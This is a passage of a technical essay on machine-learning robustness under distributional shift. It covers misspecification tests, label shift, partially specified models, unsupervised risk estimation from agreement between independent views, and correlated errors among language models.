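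Other models give less warning. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tests object detectors with methods that randomly switch off parts of a network during prediction and measure how the output varies. When the test moved from photographs to tattoos, Faster R-CNN's accuracy score fell by about 76 percent and its uncertainty nearly doubled. RT-DETRx's score fell by about 69 percent, but its uncertainty rose only slightly. For networks that work on graphs, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles of five gained little over a single network, with or without a shift. A designer can't easily find out in advance which kind of model they have, because good calibration on the training distribution only weakly predicts calibration under shift, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy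 deep learning*.

### Detecting a wrong family

Amodei and colleagues list the difficulty of detecting misspecification among the main obstacles to these methods. The econometrician Halbert White published a fairly good test for misspecification within the training range in 1981. As Wen and colleagues recount, White noticed that when a regression family is correct, weighted and unweighted least squares converge to the same parameters, whatever fixed weights the analyst chooses. If the two fits differ by more than chance allows, the family is wrong. The weights simulate a covariate shift, so the analyst needs no data from p*.

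In the example with training inputs from 0 to 2, the unweighted line has a slope of 2, and the line fitted only to inputs above 1 has a slope of 3. If the linear family were correct, the difference between the two slopes would have a standard error of about √(21σ²/n). The difference of 1 is more than twice that standard error once n exceeds about 84σ². Quadratics fitted to the same two sets of inputs would differ only because of noise.

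White's test uses one set of weights at a time. Wen and colleagues search over many sets through a game in which a learner chooses a model to minimize the weighted training loss and an adversary chooses the weights to maximize it. The weights must average 1 and be a sum of smooth bumps, and narrower bumps make the adversary stronger. The procedure compares the worst-case loss of the ordinary unweighted model with that of the robust model, the one that does best against the adversary. Wen and colleagues prove that if some model is at least as good as every other under all the weightings the adversary can choose, then so is the unweighted model, and the two worst-case losses are equal. If the unweighted model's worst-case loss is clearly higher, no such model exists, and weighting could help under some shift. Equal losses don't prove that such a model exists, although Wen and colleagues consider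 the exceptions contrived and never met one in their experiments.

They tried this with linear models on ten real datasets. The gap was statistically significant for two of them, one on liver disorders and one on cars' fuel consumption, where the training and test data came from different cities. Reweighting reduced the test error only on these two. On the others it brought no significant gain and sometimes increased the error. Replacing the linear models with more flexible Gaussian-kernel models made the gap insignificant on every dataset, so changing the model family was an alternative to reweighting.

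The result depends on how strong an adversary the designer allows. Wen and colleagues chose one of medium strength, because a weak adversary reveals no problem in any dataset and a strong one reveals a problem in all of them. This choice is reasonable because a slightly wrong family does little harm. If the best line stays close to the true curve over a range of inputs, no shift within that range can make its error large. But the designer then needs some idea of which shifts to expect.

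Neither test can detect an error outside the training range, because both only reweight training examples. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true relation is y = x² up to 1 but y = 2x − 1 beyond it. This relation is the same in training and testing, so the covariate shift assumption holds. The quadratic family fits the training data except for noise, and it passes White's test and the game with any weights. With enough data, bootstrapped quadratics also agree with each other between 1 and 2, where their average squared error is 1/5. Unlabeled test inputs would show that the model is extrapolating, but not how y depends on x beyond 1.

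## What can be assumed instead of covariate shift or a fully correct model?

The covariate shift assumption is about p*(y|x), but unlabeled inputs from p* give information only about p*(x). Those inputs are consistent with any labeling, as in the earlier example of the swapped digits, so a designer without test labels cannot test the assumption. Amodei and colleagues consider this a particular problem for safety because a system that relies on a false assumption can fail silently.

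Some assumption is still necessary. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even a designer who knows p0(x, y) and p*(x) perfectly can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on p* only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible p*(y|x). So measuring accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the best predictor.

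### Label shift

A generative model for label shift factors the joint distribution as p(x, y) = p(y)p(x|y). Only p(y) changes, so the designer can learn p(x|y) from the labeled training data and then only has to find the new p(y).

Under label shift, a detector that flags 80 percent of positives and 10 percent of negatives keeps those rates on new inputs. If a share π of the new inputs is positive, the flag rate is q = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π. The marginal likelihood of k flags among m inputs is proportional to q^k (1 − q)^(m−k), which is largest when q equals the observed rate k/m. An observed rate of 45 percent therefore gives π = 0.5 and an error rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 15 percent.

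The designer can also update the predictions. Suppose 20 percent of the training examples were positive, so a flagged input had a two-thirds chance of being positive, or odds of 2:1. The overall odds of a positive have since risen fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. The odds for a flagged input also rise fourfold, to 8:1, which is a probability of 89 percent.

Assuming covariate shift instead of label shift gives different answers from the same data. If the flag is the only input, covariate shift means a flagged input is still two-thirds likely to be positive, and an unflagged one about 5 percent likely. A flag rate of 45 percent then implies that 33 percent of inputs are positive and that the detector is wrong on 18 percent. Garg and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for any classifier when the inputs come from two overlapping normal distributions. A method that estimates the error correctly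 under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

Unlabeled data can show that the label shift assumption is false, which it cannot do for covariate shift. No value of π gives a flag rate above 80 percent or below 10 percent, so a rate of 90 percent in a large sample would refute the assumption. A detector with ten score levels allows a stricter test, because a single unknown π must fit nine independent frequencies. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" counts this testability as an advantage of generative models.

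The test can still miss serious errors. Suppose the false-alarm rate has risen to 30 percent and the detector flags 45 percent of inputs. Then 0.3 + 0.5π = 0.45, so only 30 percent of inputs are positive, and the detector is wrong on 27 percent of all inputs instead of 15 percent. The designer can't detect this from the flag rate, and even with 100,000 unlabeled inputs would still estimate 50 percent positives, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

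A correct family of predictors makes weights unnecessary under covariate shift, but not under label shift. Gogolashvili (2022) explains in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* that label shift changes p(y|x) itself, so an unweighted fit converges to the relation in the training data, and a larger family only approximates that wrong relation more closely. Gogolashvili simulated a cubic relation with noise and fitted polynomials of degrees 2 and 3 to 200 training points. Under covariate shift, the unweighted cubic did about as well as the weighted one. Under label shift, leaving out the weights clearly increased the error for both degrees.

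Gogolashvili points out that one can instead train a classifier without the weights and then correct its output probabilities, as in the odds calculation above. This is probably the better option for large neural networks, since Byrd and Lipton found that class weights lost most of their effect over long training. However, the correction requires the network's probabilities to be accurate on p0.

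### When unlabeled data make a model worse

In the detector example, labeled data fixed p(x|y) and the unlabeled data determined only π. In larger models, designers often let the marginal likelihood adjust p(x|y) as well. Amodei and colleagues warn that if the model is wrong, this approach is even more fragile than modeling p(y|x) alone.

One study they cite, Merialdo's *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model* (1994), labels each word with its part of speech. The model assumes that each tag depends only on the two tags before it and each word only on its own tag, which is a useful simplification but not true of English. Merialdo first estimated the probabilities from counts in hand-tagged sentences. An algorithm then adjusted them over several rounds to raise the marginal likelihood of about a million words of untagged text. The table gives the percentage of words tagged correctly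 in a separate test set.

| Hand-tagged sentences | At the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.6 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| 2,000 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| 40,186 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 95.2 |

Unlabeled text helped when there was little hand-tagged text. With all of the hand-tagged text, it raised the number of errors by about 60 percent, even though the algorithm never lowers the likelihood. All the text came from the same news agency, so the errors increased without any distributional shift.

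In *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, Liang and Klein (2008) fitted three kinds of language model to labeled sentences and then maximized the marginal likelihood of the sentences alone. This raised the likelihood but lowered the accuracy. Marginal likelihood measures only how well a model predicts the words, so the algorithm changes the meaning of the tags whenever that improves the prediction. For example, annotators had tagged modifiers such as "stock-index" sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, and training shifted them toward adjectives. A tag that at first covered only the symbol "#" came to include words such as "Oct." and "Chapter", which also come before numbers. When the data did come from the model family, the same algorithm could sometimes recover the true parameters given enough examples, which supports the view that misspecification caused the decline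 in accuracy.

### Specifying only part of the distribution

Amodei and colleagues' alternative is the partially specified model, which makes assumptions about some aspects of the distribution and few or none about the rest. Their example is a linear regression,

y = w*·x + v, with E[v|x] = 0,

where w*·x is a weighted sum of the input variables and v is noise that averages zero at every x. Multiplying both sides by x and averaging gives

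E[xy] = E[xxᵀ]w* + E[xv].

The last term is zero because v averages zero at every x. So w* = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xy], as long as no input variable is a linear combination of the others. The designer can estimate both averages from labeled training data.

The result is ordinary least squares, but the derivation assumes much less than maximum likelihood does. The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed, and it can be larger for some inputs than for others. It can even change between p0 and p*, which covariate shift does not allow, as long as it still averages zero at every x. The same w* then minimizes the squared error on p*, whichever inputs are common there.

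The model still has to be well-specified, but only for the average of y, which must be linear in x. In the earlier example of y = x², least squares makes a line's errors uncorrelated with x but cannot make them average zero at every x, so the best line still depends on p(x).

Econometricians have extended this idea in several ways. One is the generalized method of moments, which starts from any set of quantities that should average zero at the true parameters and chooses the parameters that bring the sample averages closest to zero. If there are more quantities than parameters, how far the averages remain from zero can be used to test the model. For instance, requiring the errors to be uncorrelated with x² as well as x would show that the line fitted to y = x² is the wrong model.

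Instrumental variables can be used to estimate w* when the noise v is correlated with x. Suppose a shop charges more for ice cream on hot days, when people also want more of it. A regression of sales, y, on price, x, then mixes the effect of price with the effect of heat. The cost of milk, z, affects the price but not how much ice cream people want, so E[zv] = 0. With every variable measured from its average, w* = E[zy]/E[zx]. This estimate remains correct if the shop later sets prices at random, a change that violates the covariate shift assumption because price no longer predicts the weather.

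### Estimating errors from agreement

A designer who only wants to know how often a model is wrong can specify even less and use unsupervised risk estimation, which estimates a model's error on a new distribution from unlabeled data. Amodei and colleagues point out that this might work even when p* looks nothing like p0 and accurate prediction is hopeless, because the method then only has to report a high risk.

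One way to do this is to measure how often several sources of evidence agree. Suppose three detectors make independent errors, and each is wrong equally often on positives and negatives. Two detectors with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If c = 2a − 1 for each detector, then twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals c₁c₂. Agreement rates of 74, 66 and 62 percent give

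c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32, c₂c₃ = 0.24.

So c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Taking c₁ = 0.8 gives accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, without using any labels. But c₁ = −0.8 is also a solution, with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent. In that solution the labels have swapped meaning, and the designer has to rule it out on other grounds.

Steinhardt and Liang extend this approach to any number of classes and to losses that depend on a model's probabilities, not only its final answer. They assume that each input splits into three parts, called views, that are independent of each other once the label is known. The model must add up a score from each view, but it can compute each score in any way, such as with a neural network.

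Let h_v be the list of scores that view v gives to the k labels. Let M_v be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average score for label i when the true label is j, and let π be the list of class frequencies. Independence implies that, for any two different views v and u,

E[h_v h_uᵀ] = M_v diag(π) M_uᵀ,

where diag(π) is the matrix with π on its diagonal. Similar equations hold for single views and for all three together. The left-hand sides are averages of model outputs, so unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate them. Tensor decomposition then breaks the three-way table of averages into k simple products, one for each class, which gives the matrices and the class frequencies. The risk follows from the average scores of the correct labels.

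The decomposition does not show which class is which. Steinhardt and Liang choose the assignment with the lowest risk, which is correct if the model still matches the true labels on average. Two views are not enough to determine the risk exactly.

The moment equations require only averages, whereas maximum likelihood would require a model of the whole distribution of the scores, and a wrong model would give a wrong risk estimate. The guarantee therefore holds no matter how much p* differs from p0 or how wrong the classifier's model family is. It requires more unlabeled examples when there are more classes, when the rarest class is rarer, and when the classes are harder to tell apart, but the number required does not depend on how many parameters the model has.

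Steinhardt and Liang evaluated their method on images built by picking a digit, sampling three handwritten examples of it at random, and taking every third pixel from each, which guarantees three independent views. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and tested it on 10,000 whose brightness they had distorted according to distance from the center, with a strength from 0 to 10. The method estimated the risk accurately. Retraining the model with the estimated risk made it worse on small distortions but far more robust to large ones, where it performed about as well as a model trained on the test distribution. Starting from only 300 labeled images also generally worked, but the results varied more. These experiments show that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but not that real data satisfy it.

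### Is independence easier to defend than covariate shift?

An advantage of the independence assumption is that it can be partly tested with unlabeled data. With two classes, three yes-or-no votes give seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns (the share of positives and two error rates for each voter), so no equation is left over as a check. A fourth vote gives 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, which leaves six checks. The assumption can also be weakened. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, which makes the three views of a 4 dependent on each other. Steinhardt and Liang show that it can be enough for the views to be independent within each way of writing the digit.

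But shared errors can make the estimate too optimistic. Suppose all three detectors from the earlier example give the same wrong answer on 10 percent of inputs, and nothing else changes. Their agreement rates rise to 76.6, 69.4 and 65.8 percent. The calculation then puts the first detector's accuracy at 90.4 percent, when it has fallen to 81 percent.

Current language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best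 single model's 90.5 percent. These results are about separate models rather than views within one model, but polling several models is an obvious way to get several votes.

Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework, and leave open how much dependence between the views is acceptable. Assuming independence seems preferable to assuming covariate shift mainly when a designer has a specific reason to expect unrelated errors, such as sensors that fail for different reasons, and has enough views to check this.

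Amodei and colleagues also explain the appeal of partial specification by analogy with software contracts, which guarantee a program's behavior under stated conditions. Most machine-learning systems have only an implicit contract that they work if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is hard to check and rarely true. Under a partially specified model, the distributions need to match only in the ways the model specifies. However, Amodei and colleagues question whether such models can scale to complex modern applications or are limited to simple situations and cautious predictions.

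### Later methods for estimating accuracy

Many later methods use the model's confidence instead of an explicit independence assumption. One is Garg and colleagues' Average Thresholded Confidence. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of held-out examples from p0, the designer finds the confidence level that 90 percent of those examples exceed. If only 70 percent of inputs from p* exceed that level, the estimated accuracy on p* is 70 percent. On various image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail under some shifts. It would fail, for example, for the speech recognizer that remains highly confident when it mistranscribes noisy recordings.

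More recent work tries to get better signals. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, use a network's raw scores, which contain information lost when the network converts them into probabilities. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), existing methods are still mainly rules of thumb based on the outputs of the model being evaluated, and these become less reliable under shift. Its own method adds evidence from a second, more general model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, do something similar for language models. They found that disagreement with a second model identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did, on tests of knowledge, retrieval and mathematics.

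A second model helps only when it doesn't share the first one's mistake. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, describe a related problem within single models, which sometimes gave the same wrong answer to every variant of a financial question. No method based on agreement alone can detect such errors. More data may not help either. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, warn that if a method wrongly treats language-model judges as equally reliable, more comparisons can make the result "more confidently wrong". They instead estimate each judge's reliability along with the quality of the models being compared, which also requires a correct model of how judges behave.

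Two results from 2026 suggest that some labels are unavoidable. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies how to evaluate a model that may have seen the test data during training. Suppose the labeled examples are consistent with more than one rule, and the model has learned one of those rules exactly. The model is perfect if its rule is the true one and makes errors otherwise, but it gives the same answers to unlabeled questions in both cases. The evaluator's error therefore cannot shrink to zero, however many unlabeled questions they ask. Talwar's setting has no distributional shift, but the argument is close to the one about swapped labels.

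Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, calculate how many labels a related task needs. Their classifier returns a set of plausible labels that should contain the true label at least, say, 90 percent of the time for every class. If the shift can take any form, no amount of unlabeled data shows how large the sets must be. With ten classes and 95 percent confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 labeled test examples of a class before it can do better than always including that class in the set. Measuring only overall accuracy takes fewer labels. A random sample of 400 labeled examples from p* gives a model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, whatever the shift.
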